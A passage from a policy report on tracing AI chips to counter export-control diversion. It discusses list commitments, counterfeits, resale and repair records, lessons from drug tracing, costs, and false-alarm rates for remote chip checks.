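Now suppose a dishonest employee deletes chip C from the list because smugglers have sent it to China. An auditor who recalculates the tree gets a different code for the second pair, and therefore a different root. The employee can't hide the deletion by adjusting other entries, because nobody could in practice find another list that produces the published root.

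TSMC can also prove that one chip is on the list without revealing the rest. If police find chip C, TSMC gives them the code for D and the joint code for A and B. The police hash C's ID, combine the result with D's code, combine that with the joint code for A and B, and should get the published root. With 20 million chips, the proof would need only about 25 codes. Since chip IDs follow a predictable pattern, TSMC should add a secret random number to each ID before hashing it. Otherwise someone could guess D's ID and check the guess against its code.

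#### What is known about TSMC's records

The ID standard and the commitment method are well documented, and browsers already rely on a similar public log covering more than 2.5 billion website certificates. But nacicankaya infers that TSMC's list exists, citing no statement from TSMC. The post's title has TSMC "most definitely" keeping such a list, while its text has "in all likelihood".

The inference is reasonable, because manufacturers commonly store each chip's ID with its wafer test results. But TSMC may not hold the complete list. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) notes that companies that design chips but don't manufacture them rely on foundries and on separate packaging and testing firms. If Nvidia or a testing firm holds part of the record, it would have to publish a commitment too.

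#### How much the commitment would help

The main risk the post describes is that an insider could alter the records to help smugglers. It mentions that Taiwanese authorities detained three people in August 2025 for allegedly stealing TSMC's manufacturing secrets, but that case involves copying information rather than changing it. None of the public smuggling cases seems to have depended on altered factory records. Smugglers lied about who had the chips after the sale, which the commitment would not reveal.

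The root can show that the list has changed but can't restore a deleted entry, so TSMC would need secure copies of the list. It also wouldn't reveal a chip that TSMC left off the list from the start.

The proposal is still worth adopting because it should cost very little, and a commitment is most convincing if it predates any dispute. It could matter more for a future AI treaty than for export controls. Governments that wanted to rule out secret data centers would need to know how many chips exist to work out how many were missing. A list committed to years earlier would be hard for either Washington or Beijing to rewrite.

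### Are counterfeit AI chips a real problem?

The US military has worried about counterfeit electronics for much longer than about smuggled AI chips, and it issued its main rule on counterfeit parts in May 2014 (Department of Defense, 2014). The current contract clause, *Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023), defines counterfeits broadly to include used parts sold as new and parts with false serial numbers. An H100 that has run for two years could therefore count as counterfeit if someone sells it as new.

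The clause mainly affects larger contractors. They must test parts according to risk, have a process for tracking them from the original manufacturer, and report suspected fakes to a database shared by government and industry. They can't return a suspect part to its seller until someone confirms it is genuine, which keeps it from reaching another customer. Contractors without an acceptable system may have payments withheld and may have to pay to replace counterfeit parts. When the Department of Defense proposed a companion clause in 2015 on where parts come from, it explained that the clause was meant to cover all its contractors.

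These rules work by giving the buyer a financial reason to reject a fake, so they would do little against diversion.

The best-known industry figures come from ERAI, a company that collects reports of suspect parts. It received reports of 748 parts in 2025, 29% fewer than in 2024, according to Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report*. Most of the fall was due to an unusual batch of 248 parts that the US government reported in 2024 (ERAI, *2024 Annual Report*). Excluding that batch, the number fell by about 7%, although global chip sales grew by more than a quarter. Akhoundov suggests that much of the sales growth came from advanced AI components, which are harder to counterfeit because they are complex and tightly regulated.

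That explanation is plausible, but ERAI's data can't establish it. Nearly half the reports came from independent distributors and only 4% from the companies that make the components. A Chinese company that bought a fake H100 from a smuggler would be unlikely to report it. Supermicro was among the brands reported to ERAI for the first time in 2025, though the report doesn't describe the part.

Some gaming cards are outright fakes. *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die* (Nasir, 2026) describes a card with a piece of plastic where the processor should be. The memory didn't work either, and the markings gave a production date of 2030. A data center would discover a fake like this as soon as it tried to use the card.

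Used or altered chips are a more realistic danger because they can still work. Among the suspected counterfeits in ERAI's 2025 data, 24% had passed an electrical test and only 12% had failed one. Buyers of second-hand AI chips therefore can't rely on a chip working as proof that it is what the seller claims.

There is little public evidence that fake AI accelerators are a large problem. In the known smuggling cases, false identities mainly helped hide genuine chips. The alleged replicas were meant to convince inspectors that the real servers had never left, and the SANDKYAN labels were meant to get real GPUs past customs.

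#### Noticing the second use

Drug regulators detect copied codes by checking whether a code is used twice, and the same method can work for chips. SC Magazine described a scheme in which a company that builds circuit boards checks each chip's ID against the manufacturer's list and then records the ID as used. If the same ID appears again, at least one of the chips is probably counterfeit.

A medicine pack's code is used up when the pharmacist dispenses it, but an AI chip has to keep proving its identity for years. A tracking system would therefore check whether the same identity appears in two places at once. If chips in Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta both replied with the same key on the same afternoon, someone must have copied it. If one of the chips stayed offline, the system would receive only one reply and raise no alarm.

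### Standards for tracing chips

The semiconductor industry is better at recording what is inside a product than who has held it. SEMI, an industry association, has a standard called E142 for recording how a system is assembled, from the wafer to the finished machine, which is an aggregation record. SEMI also began writing a standard for the chain of custody between companies, but decided to build agreement among companies and other standards bodies first, according to Huntley's *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain*.

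The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, is trying to produce that agreement. Chip companies at its April 2025 workshop named traceability as their top goal. NIST also invited cloud companies, carmakers and government departments to its second workshop, in January 2026 (NIST, *Semiconductor Traceability and Provenance Workshop*). Engineers from Google and Microsoft said that cloud companies have to verify that their hardware is authentic but can't do it alone (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026, *Chip Traceability Viewpoint*).

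*Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) reports that participants were willing to agree on shared terms and ways of exchanging data, but few wanted to replace their own systems with a universal one. One group hoped to agree on a minimum set of data within six months and then test it. NIST planned to start building a prototype in mid-2026 and will probably hold a workshop on its progress in spring 2027.

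The Semiconductor Industry Association opposes much of NIST's draft framework. It argues that records of suppliers contain trade secrets, and that a customer who learned which firm designed a chip might hire away its engineers. It wants a voluntary system that stores only links to data each company keeps itself, and that limits bulk searches that could reveal a competitor's sales.

Most of this objection doesn't apply to an AI chip registry, which needs to record who holds a chip, not who supplied the chemicals to make it. But customer lists are also sensitive, so officials should restrict who can search them. TSMC could publish its commitment without going against the association's wishes, because the list would stay with TSMC.

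A registry for AI chips also doesn't need to wait for the wider effort, which covers everything from data-center processors to car parts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers a chip registry feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen plants could make advanced chips in 2023. But the NIST workshops mainly aim to help buyers learn where a chip came from. BIS also needs to know where the chip went, and a standard that ends at delivery won't provide that information.

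### Which method suits which check?

An inspector can use labels to count servers and find the ones on a list, but should then choose some at random, switch them on and check the chips' identities. Reading the fused IDs would work if the manufacturer provides a way to do it. A signed reply from the chip is better if the inspector connects directly to the server, because nobody can produce one from a written list of IDs.

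The sample can be small if many of the servers are replicas. If half are, checking five gives a 97% chance of finding at least one. If only a tenth are, the inspector has to check about 30 for a similar chance. These odds assume that the inspector chooses the servers, since an owner who chose them would offer the real ones.

Only the secret key is strong enough for a remote check. A label or fused ID sent over the internet is just the owner's claim, even if the original is hard to alter. An official can still ask the manufacturer to compare such claims with its sales records, as Gigabyte did with the serial numbers from Shanghai, but the claims don't prove that the owner has the chip.

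A registry should record all three identifiers and link them. Investigators may find only a serial number in a contract, a bare processor in a repair shop, or a signed reply from an unexpected network. Any one of these should be enough to find the chip's entry and its last reported owner.

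## What happens to the record when chips are resold, repaired or taken apart?

A tracking record is usually most accurate on the day a product leaves the factory. Later, people return, repackage or repair the product, or sell parts of it, and the record becomes wrong unless someone updates it. Drug law has rules for most of these events. The chip proposals mainly cover sales and location, although an AI server's owner and parts can both change several times.

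### Returned, repackaged and dispensed drugs

Pharmacies often send unopened medicine back to the wholesaler, for instance because they ordered too much. An industry survey from before the current rules, reported in Packaging World's *HDA surveys show promising DSCSA-ready results*, put these returns at 2% to 3% of sales, or nearly 59 million units a year. The pharmacy doesn't have to send sale documents with a return, so the wholesaler can't see where the pack has been since it left the warehouse.

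Before reselling a pack returned by a pharmacy, the wholesaler must check that the pack's code matches one the manufacturer issued and look for the original sale in its own records. If the pharmacy bought the pack from someone else, the wholesaler will find no matching sale and may not accept the return. The second check is harder to cheat because the pharmacy can't edit the wholesaler's records. Wholesalers have had to check codes since November 2019, but FDA put off enforcement several times, eventually until at least November 2024, because of concerns that wholesalers weren't ready.

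Repackaging disrupts the record more, because a firm that divides a bottle of 500 tablets into small packs throws away the original package and its serial number. U.S. law requires the firm to print a new code on each small pack and to keep, for at least six years, records that link the new codes to the manufacturer's. An investigator can then trace a small pack to the original bottle. But the link exists only in the repackager's files, so a dishonest firm could link one genuine bottle to more tablets than it held. An inspector would notice only by comparing the number of tablets the firm bought with the number it sold.

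The record normally ends when a patient receives the medicine. American pharmacies don't report this step, which helped the network that bought HIV medicines back from patients. In the EU, the pharmacist's scan retires the code, and the pack may return to saleable stock only if it meets the conditions for reactivation. Ending the record there makes sense for a medicine, which should have only one user. An AI chip often has several, since a server is still valuable when a cloud company has finished with it.

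### How long AI chips stay valuable

Large cloud companies have retired older Nvidia chips seven to nine years after launch, according to Zeoli's *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026). Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip launched, and Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight. The chips still worked in each of these cases.

GPUs rarely need replacing. Operators of Delta, an American academic supercomputer, replaced A100s at a rate of 0.36% a year and H100s at 0.82%. These rates are rough because they come from only six replacements, about two of them H100s. If they are typical, between 13% and 28% of eight-GPU servers would need at least one replacement within five years. A registry that listed only each server's original modules would be wrong about a sizable minority of servers by the time they were resold.

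Future demand for old chips is more controversial. In late 2025 Mihir Kshirsagar argued in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* that the second-hand market was too weak to support high resale prices. Each new generation does more work per watt, so a data center with limited power can earn more by replacing its old chips. The companies equipped to run used chips are largely the ones that want to sell them. H100 rental prices had fallen from a peak of over $8 an hour to about $2.10.

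Prices have since risen. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that the hourly price of a one-year H100 rental rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By September, an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, about half the price of the much newer B200, according to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). These prices are for different kinds of rental, so they don't form a single series, but both rose quickly.

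Resale prices have risen too. An index from Barkr, a firm that tracks the used-GPU market, reached a record in March 2026, 18% above its level in July 2024. The cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract running into 2029 for A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

Kshirsagar's argument about power could still prove right once newer chips are easier to get. For tracking, this would mainly affect when chips change hands. High rents give companies a reason to keep old chips, and SemiAnalysis reports that some customers have renewed H100 contracts through 2028. If rents fell sharply, many of these chips could reach the second-hand market at around the same time. Dealers are already preparing for this trade. Compute Exchange, which used to arrange only rentals, opened a marketplace for used and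 refurbished H100s and A100s in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026).

### The life of one server

Suppose a cloud company in Texas buys a server with eight H200s. A registry could list the server's serial number, the serial numbers of its eight modules, or the identifiers of the eight processors, and any of these lists would be correct on the day of delivery.

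#### A failed module

In the second year, one module fails. Nvidia usually replaces defective GPUs under a warranty that normally lasts three years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). After the replacement, the registry should show the new module in the server and the failed one in Nvidia's possession.

A warranty replacement is likely to be reported well, because the owner wants a working module and Nvidia wants to confirm that the broken one is under warranty. But someone also has to track the failed module after it leaves the server, because its processor may still work if the fault is in the memory or circuit board.

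#### Resale

In the fourth year, the cloud company sells the server to a firm in Malaysia. The registry should record the new owner, the new location and the modules now inside. The seller has good reason to report the sale if it remains responsible for the server until it does. An honest buyer may want a clean record so that it can resell the server later, but a front company would confirm the purchase just as readily.

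#### Modules sold separately

The Malaysian firm later removes four modules and sells them to four customers. The server still has its original label, but its aggregation record is now wrong, and each of the four modules needs a new owner in the registry. Neither side has much reason to report these sales. The seller would have to do the paperwork four times, and a buyer who only wants a spare part can just test whether it works.

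#### Bankruptcy

The Malaysian firm then goes bankrupt, and a liquidator takes control of the server. The registry should record the liquidator, and then whoever buys the server at auction. A liquidator's job is to raise money for creditors, so they might not check whether the highest bidder is allowed to have the chips unless the law requires it.

A lender that accepted the GPUs as collateral would be more helpful, because it probably has its own list of serial numbers, like the ones journalists found in Chinese loan filings, and it loses money if any GPUs are missing. Without such a lender, the liquidator has to rely on the bankrupt firm's inventory and might write off missing GPUs as lost. The registry should keep those GPUs listed as missing, because they may still be running somewhere.

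#### Scrapping

Eventually the last owner sends the server to a recycler. The registry should close a chip's entry only when it has evidence that the chip was destroyed. Reporting a chip as scrapped ends the owner's duties, so an owner who has secretly sold a working chip has just as much reason to report it scrapped as one who has actually scrapped it. A false report is worse than no report, because officials will stop looking for the chip.

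The table shows what a registry at each level could miss.

| Event | Server-level registry | Module-level registry | Chip-level registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty replacement | The replacement and the failed module | A processor that a repairer moves to another board | Little, if Nvidia reports both chips |
| Resale of the whole server | Earlier changes to its contents | Processors that repairers moved earlier | Little, if the reported buyer really has it |
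| Four modules sold separately | Half the GPUs | The new owners, if nobody reports the sales | The new owners, if nobody reports the sales |
| Bankruptcy | Modules missing from the case | Where the missing modules went | Where the missing chips went |
| Scrapping | Modules removed beforehand | Processors removed from their boards beforehand | Chips falsely reported as destroyed |

A server-level registry would become inaccurate even if everyone followed its rules, so it is a poor choice for hardware that lasts this long. A chip-level registry would lose the least information, but someone has to run each server to identify its chips. A reasonable compromise is to update the registry by module, since technicians already handle module serial numbers, and to check the processors when a server is sold or repaired.

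Even a detailed record of the GPUs' owners and locations would not show who is using them. SemiAnalysis has heard of customers dividing up the clusters they rent and subletting them, which changes neither the owner nor the location.

### The repair trade in China

Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted chips in China, so independent workshops do it. A July 2025 Reuters investigation, carried by BNN Bloomberg, reported that about a dozen small firms offered this service. One could repair up to 500 AI chips a month and tested them in a room with space for 256 servers. Another could repair up to 200. The work included testing software, replacing fans and other broken parts, and finding faults in memory and circuit boards.

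The two firms said they mostly repaired H100s. Washington had banned sales of the H100 to China before the chip launched, so the repair trade is good evidence of smuggling. It is less useful for measuring how much smuggling occurred, because the firms described their own capacity, which may be higher than their actual sales, and they also repaired A100s, some of which had reached China legally before the ban.

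Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. Delta's replacement rates, at under 1% a year, may be lower partly because many repairs, such as a new fan, don't involve replacing the GPU, and partly because some of the chips in China had run around the clock for years. Repair firms also have an interest in making breakdowns sound common, so Delta's figures are probably a better guide to well-maintained data centers, though not necessarily to China.

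The existence of these firms suggests that using restricted products without official support is viable, although an Nvidia spokesperson called it "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". One firm charged the equivalent of $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU. At Ornn's price for September 2026, an H100 would earn $2,800 in about five weeks of continuous rental, before electricity and other costs. Rents in China may differ, but they would have to be far lower to make repair a bad investment.

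A chip is also separated from its records when a repair workshop moves it to another board. Chinese workshops have no duty to report this to an American registry. A chip registry would need every repairer to link the old and new board numbers, as drug repackagers do with their codes.

Rebuilt graphics cards would cause a similar problem. One of the repair firms grew out of a business that had fixed Nvidia's gaming GPUs for 15 years, so some of the skills overlap. If a workshop moved a gaming processor to a new board with more memory for AI work, the processor would keep its fused ID but lose its link to the original card. A registry limited to data-center chips would not have listed that card at all. Registering every gamer's card would be excessive, but a registry could cover bulk purchases of thousands of cards.

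### Chips sold before the rules

Regulators also have to decide what to do about products sold before tracking began. For drugs, FDA's *Grandfathering Policy for Packages and Homogenous Cases of Product* (2018) exempts packs without a code from the coding rules until they expire, provided a manufacturer or repackager packed them before November 27, 2018. The exemption requires supporting documents, such as a record of a sale before that date. Wholesalers and pharmacies still have to pass on the usual sale documents and investigate suspicious packs.

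The exemption has no end date, but the FDA expected relatively few of these packs to remain by November 2023. Medicines expire, so most exempt packs leave the market without further action. Basic checks under the Chip Security Act might not start until December 2027, and because AI chips have no expiry date, one sold shortly before then could still be working in the mid-2030s. Exempting old stock would also exempt the chips that smugglers have already brought into China, which are among those US officials most want to find.

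The August 2025 draft of the act would cover an older chip once someone moves or transfers it, but officials are unlikely to learn of the move if the chip is not on any list.

Another part of the DSCSA offers a better model. For medicines that entered the supply chain before January 1, 2015, sellers didn't have to reconstruct earlier sales. The history began with whoever owned the medicine on that date. A chip registry could likewise ask every large owner to declare the chips it owns on a set date. Nvidia and the server makers could then compare the declarations with their sales to list the chips nobody had declared.

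At first, many chips on that list would belong to honest owners who had missed the deadline or were outside American jurisdiction. The list also wouldn't show where any chip was. But if a listed chip later turned up at a repair shop or in a resale, officials would know that it had been missing and who had first bought it.

Any exemption should apply to individual chips rather than whole servers, because an exempt server may contain newer modules a few years later. The manufacturer can work out a chip's age from production records, so a false claim about age should be easy to expose once someone reads the chip's identifier.

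### Possible remedies

#### Transfer notices

The buyer and the seller should both have to confirm each transfer to the registry, for example within seven days. Otherwise, a seller could escape responsibility for a chip by naming a company that never received it. These notices are cheap and would keep honest owners' records up to date. But a buyer and seller who cooperate can still confirm a false sale, as Safe Chain's suppliers did with their invented drug histories.

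#### Deposits

A deposit gives owners a financial reason to keep the registry informed. Suppose the manufacturer pays 5% of a chip's price, and the registry refunds it in five yearly installments to whoever can show they have the chip. For an H100 at its release price of $34,000, the deposit would be $1,700 and each installment $340. If nobody claims an installment, officials have a reason to contact the last owner.

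The $340 deposit is far too small to deter smugglers, since an H100 earns that much in rent in a little over four days at Ornn's September price. A smuggler would give up the refund, but an honest owner might claim it, so the deposit would mainly help separate forgetful owners from suspicious ones. It would also stop working after five years, when many chips still have years of use left.

#### Certified destruction

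An independent recycler could read each chip's identifier, shred the processor and send the registry a certificate. The registry should mark the identifier as destroyed instead of deleting it, so it can raise an alert if the chip reappears. EU wholesalers do much the same when they retire the codes of medicines they send for destruction.

Relying on recyclers to certify that chips were destroyed raises two problems. A recycler can often earn more by selling a working chip than by shredding it, so someone would have to inspect the recyclers. And if a chip is too broken to power up, nobody can read its fused ID, so the certificate would have to rely on the printed label.

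#### Repair controls

Nvidia could refuse to repair or replace a module unless the registry lists the customer as its owner. As under the rule for returned medicines, the company would check the part against its own sales records. The policy would encourage owners to report resales, because an unregistered buyer would lose the warranty.

This incentive is strongest during the typical three-year warranty, which may cover less than half of a chip's working life. The workshops in China show that determined owners can manage without Nvidia's support. An honest buyer of used chips could also lose support because an earlier owner forgot to file a notice.

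#### Regular proof of possession

The rules could also require the owner to prove every few months that it still has each chip, by having the chip sign a reply with its secret key. This is the most promising of the five remedies because a chip that has left its owner's control will usually miss the next check, even if nobody reports a sale, repair or theft.

A chip may fail to answer a check because it is broken or packed in a box as a spare. Old chips may eventually become unable to answer. Zeoli notes that Nvidia dropped support for its Volta generation, which includes the V100, from version 13.0 of its CUDA software in August 2025, eight years after Volta's launch. If Nvidia ended support for tracking software on the same schedule, working chips would stop answering checks.

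Officials would need other records to interpret a missed check. A warranty claim or a confirmed sale might explain why the chip wasn't checked and give officials a second company to ask. If the owner has no such record and can't produce the chip, an inspector should visit.

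## What does tracking cost, and how costly are false alarms?

Checking AI chips remotely would cost very little compared with their price. Following up on missed checks would cost more, because someone has to find out whether the chip is in China or just in a storeroom. Drug companies similarly still pay staff to investigate mismatched records years after buying the printers and databases for tracking, and the mismatches often turn out to be simple mistakes.

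### Drug tracing

Most public cost figures for the DSCSA are forecasts, not records of what firms spent. For example, Pew Charitable Trusts' *Implementing a Pharmaceutical Serialization and Traceability System in the United States* (2014) describes the investments firms expected to make, using data from 2013, the year Congress passed the law.

#### Manufacturers and wholesalers

Manufacturers had to upgrade every packaging line to print and record serial numbers. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *2014 Product Security Report* (2014) put the basic cost at $150,000 to $300,000 per line and the number of lines worldwide in the tens of thousands. For 20,000 lines, that comes to $3 billion to $6 billion. Much of this equipment also meets the EU's rules, so the DSCSA isn't responsible for the whole cost.

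Manufacturers estimated that a medium-sized drugmaker would pay roughly $36 million for a complete system, according to FDAnews' *Manufacturers Estimate Price Tag for Track-and-Trace* (2014). At the prices above, that would equip at least 120 lines, probably far more than such a company has. Either most of the money was for other things, such as software and warehouse work, or the estimate was too high.

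For wholesalers, much of the cost is labor. In *Serialization of Prescription Drugs in the US*, a summary of their MIT thesis, Nabiyeva and Wu calculate this cost by multiplying the time a task takes by the number of times workers do it and by their wage. A wholesaler that receives 10 million cases a year and takes ten seconds per scan would spend about 28,000 hours a year scanning only the cases. Scanning 40 packs in every case would take 40 times as long, which is why wholesalers prefer to use aggregation records. But aggregation needs extra equipment, and in the thesis the choice between the two methods changed the total cost over ten years by only one or two percentage points.

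The choice of database mattered much more. Nabiyeva and Wu estimated that a central database would cost 67% to 96% more over ten years than letting each firm keep its own records. They still preferred a central one because they expected it to be more reliable. Their percentages depend on many assumptions, but the FDA's decentralized approach appears to have saved the industry money while making traces slower. The choice is much easier for a chip registry, because records for 20 million chips would fit on a laptop if each entry took up 10 kilobytes.

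#### Pharmacies

The best-known estimate for pharmacies comes from two trade groups that opposed an earlier tracking bill and so had an obvious reason to choose pessimistic assumptions. Their study put the first-year cost at $84,000 to $110,000 per store, according to Butschli's *Track-and-trace mandate could be costly*. This included hardware, software and extra labor, but not the data centers that pharmacies might need or changes at their distribution centers. The groups warned that the cost could reach 2% of a pharmacy's sales, when the average net profit margin was 3%.

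The average independent pharmacy filled 67,601 prescriptions in 2024, according to NCPA (2025), the association for these pharmacies and one of the two groups behind the study. At that volume, the first year would cost $1.24 to $1.63 per prescription, compared with average sales of about $80. A store that filled only 20,000 prescriptions but needed the same equipment would pay $4.20 to $5.50 per prescription. This higher cost per prescription is the best argument for treating small pharmacies differently, though their actual costs may be lower if a wholesaler provides the software.

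Better figures should come from the assessment of small pharmacies that the FDA began in August 2026. APhA and NCPA's *Development of Small Dispensers Assessment Under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* (2023) proposed asking each pharmacy how much it had spent. The answer options on the draft form ranged from less than $50,000 to more than $150,000, but they don't show what anyone paid. The FDA must consider the results of the assessment when it offers small pharmacies more time or waivers for economic hardship, according to ArentFox Schiff.

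#### Governments and the EU

Governments pay much less than industry. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2013) estimated that a House bill on drug tracing would cost the federal government $39 million over five years. *Costs of Proposed Pharmaceutical Track and Trace System Come into Focus* (Gaffney, 2013) reports that the CBO named recordkeeping and product checks among the main expenses for industry but did not explore how much they would cost. The CBO expected a similar Senate bill to add little to industry's costs because California already had comparable requirements. *US Senate Track and Trace Bill Will Not Place a Heavy Burden* (Brennan, 2013) reports that an industry consultant called this view "misguided". The CBO was estimating what the bill would add to costs under existing law, which can be small even if tracing is expensive.

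The EU system handles about 10 billion packs a year, so every €100 million that manufacturers spend on its databases adds one cent to the cost of a pack. Pharmacists' time could easily cost more. If scanning adds three seconds per pack, European pharmacies and hospitals spend over 8 million hours a year on it, equivalent to more than 4,000 full-time jobs.

### Who pays for tracing minerals?

The American conflict-minerals rule applies to listed companies, but their suppliers do much of the work. A firm that makes capacitors may have to answer similar questions from hundreds of customers, even if it never files anything with the SEC.

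ITSCI charges levies on the ore it tags. Smelters can buy ore from other countries at the world price, so exporters can't easily pass the levies on to them and will probably pay miners less instead. The miners, who dig by hand, may therefore bear part of the cost of reassuring companies that sell laptops.

Losing work costs miners far more than a levy does. If the American law caused even part of the fall in mining jobs that Jeffrey Bloem found, the lost wages are a cost of the law that no company's compliance budget includes.

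### What would it cost to check chips?

Timing a chip's replies needs little new equipment. The chips already have the communication hardware, so Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

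IAPS's figure of $1 million for the software works out to 20 cents per chip across 5 million chips, or less than a thousandth of one percent of an H100's $34,000 release price. By comparison, the pharmacies' estimated first-year cost was about 2% of their sales. Even if IAPS's figure is too low by a factor of 100, the software would cost $20 per chip.

Physical inspections cost more because someone has to travel. If a visit costs $20,000, inspecting a site with 5,000 chips costs $4 per chip, but inspecting an office with one eight-chip server costs $2,500 per chip. That is over 7% of the chip's price, and the inspector may have to return the following year.

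The Congressional Budget Office estimate for the Chip Security Act covers only BIS's extra staff, at an average of $240,000 a year each. It leaves out what exporters would spend on location checks. Exporters already need a license, and the CBO doesn't count new license conditions as mandates on the private sector. As with drugs, a low official estimate is a poor guide to the cost to industry.

### CSET's cost simulation

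CSET's researchers compared pings with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, modeling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

A simplified example, with invented numbers apart from IAPS's estimate, shows why pings have such an advantage. Suppose 5 million chips should be at 1,000 sites, but smugglers have diverted 50,000 of them. Pings cost $1 million and detect 80% of the diverted chips, which is $25 per chip found. Visiting every site at $20,000 a visit costs $20 million, which is $400 per chip found even if inspectors detect every diverted chip.

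Inspectors could lower the cost by visiting only suspicious sites. If 50 such visits revealed half of the 50,000 diverted chips, the cost would fall to $40 per diverted chip found. The visits would have to reveal more than 40,000 of those chips to cost less per chip than pings. Inspectors could hardly choose sites that well without good information, which pings provide cheaply.

With 10 million scenarios, the result is unlikely to depend on any one guess about wages or travel costs. But any assumption that all the scenarios share remains untested. Smugglers' behavior is especially hard to model, because they will adapt to whichever method BIS chooses.

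Pings also can't replace every visit, because chips in transit or storage don't respond to them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar 2026), a report for IAPS, suggests using pings for routine checks and ordering a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. The system's cost therefore depends heavily on how often pings lead to a visit.

### Lost sales and trust

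Tracking could cost chip companies more in lost sales than in software. The CBO expects the Chip Security Act to lead BIS to deny more export licenses. Some of those denials would stop smugglers, which is the purpose of the law, but others might stop honest buyers who can't satisfy the new conditions.

John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, told Marketplace (2025) that many potential buyers would "rightly" be uncomfortable with the surveillance involved in tracking. He also argued that making American AI harder to get gives countries such as China more reason to invest in their own.

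Nobody knows how many sales tracking would affect, but the revenue lost from even a small number would exceed the cost of the software. If tracking deterred buyers of 5,000 chips, sellers would lose $170 million at the H100's release price. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) reports that demand still exceeds supply, so sellers could probably find other buyers for now. The risk will grow if supply catches up or Chinese chips become a better alternative.

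### How many alarms would be true?

An alarm is useful only if it is reasonably likely to be true. That depends on how accurate the check is and how common diversion is. The example below compares a check on 5 million AI chips with a check on 10 billion drug packs. The numbers are illustrative, although the 0.05% false-alarm rate for drugs matches the EU system's target for alerts.

Suppose smugglers have diverted 1% of the chips, or 50,000. The check detects 80% of these, giving 40,000 true alarms. It also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 4.95 million chips, giving 24,750 false alarms.

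Suppose 10,000 of the drug packs are fake and the check catches all of them. It also wrongly flags 0.05% of the genuine packs, or about 5 million.

| | AI chips | Drug packs |
|---|---|---|
| Units checked | 5 million | 10 billion |
| Diverted or fake units | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| True alarms | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| False alarms | 24,750 | About 5 million |
| Share of alarms that are true | 62% | 0.2% |

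The drug check is better in both respects, since it misses no fakes and has a tenth of the chip check's false-alarm rate. Yet only one in 500 of its alarms is true, because fake packs are so rare. Diverted chips are 10,000 times as common in this example.

The share of chip alarms that are true would fall quickly if smuggling became rarer. If 0.1% of the chips were diverted, there would be 4,000 true alarms and almost 25,000 false ones, so 14% would be true. A tracking system that deters smugglers would still flag honest owners, so this share could fall because the system is working. Officials shouldn't judge the system by this share alone.

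#### What this means for investigators

A chip investigator could reasonably treat every alarm in the main example as a serious lead, but there would be 64,750 of them. If each took an hour to resolve, they would keep about 36 people busy for a year. At the CBO's average of $240,000 per employee, that would cost $8.6 million, far more than IAPS's estimate for the software. The ten extra staff that the CBO expects BIS to need would also have other work.

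One investigation could resolve many alarms. Smugglers often divert thousands of chips at a time, and a network failure can stop a whole data center from reporting. If a typical incident involved 500 chips, the 64,750 alarms would amount to about 130 cases. BIS should therefore group alarms by owner and site before assigning staff.

A pharmacist can't treat a drug alarm as likely evidence of a crime when only one in 500 is true. The check may still be worthwhile. If each alarm takes five minutes to resolve, finding one fake takes about 42 hours of work, which is reasonable for stopping a fake cancer medicine. But pharmacists may get used to false alarms and stop looking carefully, or skip the scan, as some in Europe have admitted doing.

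American drug companies already face a similar problem with mismatched data. Large trading networks generate thousands, sometimes tens of thousands, of data problems a month, according to PharmTech's *Transforming Pharmaceutical Serialization from Compliance to Operational Intelligence* (2026). A small error at one packaging site can make several customers quarantine their stock, and finding out who has to fix the error often takes longer than fixing it. PharmTech recommends sorting the problems by cause and starting with the few types that take up most of the staff's time.

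Expired digital certificates are one such cause. They can block data between companies without a clear warning, so the first sign may be an unexplained quarantine. Chips that sign their replies also rely on certificates, so a mistake in renewing those certificates could make thousands of honest owners look suspicious on the same day.

#### Repeated checks

Repeating a check can make alarms much more or much less reliable, depending on how officials use the results. The table continues the example with 50,000 diverted chips.

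| When officials open a case | True cases | False cases | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one alarm | 40,000 | 24,750 | 62% |
| After two alarms in a row, if errors are independent | 32,000 | About 120 | 99.6% |
| After two alarms in a row, if half of the false alarms have lasting causes | 32,000 | About 12,400 | 72% |
| After any alarm in 12 monthly checks, if errors are independent | About 50,000 | About 289,000 | 15% |

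Requiring two alarms in a row removes nearly all false alarms if the cause is brief, such as a busy network. It helps much less if the cause persists, because a chip with a broken connection will fail the second check too. The 72% in the table is therefore more realistic than the 99.6%, though the true figure depends on how quickly owners make repairs.

Opening a case after any alarm during the year has the opposite effect. Almost 6% of chips that have not been diverted would raise at least one false alarm over 12 checks, and they would greatly outnumber the diverted chips. The table also overstates how many diverted chips the checks would catch, because a smuggler who can fool one check can probably fool the next.

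#### Silent chips

A diverted chip is more likely to be offline than to report that it is in China. Suppose smugglers keep all 50,000 diverted chips offline, and 2% of the other 4.95 million chips are offline because they are broken, in storage or on a closed network. If officials ignore offline chips, they find none of the diverted ones. If they treat every offline chip as an alarm, they get 50,000 true alarms and 99,000 false ones, so only 34% of the alarms are true.

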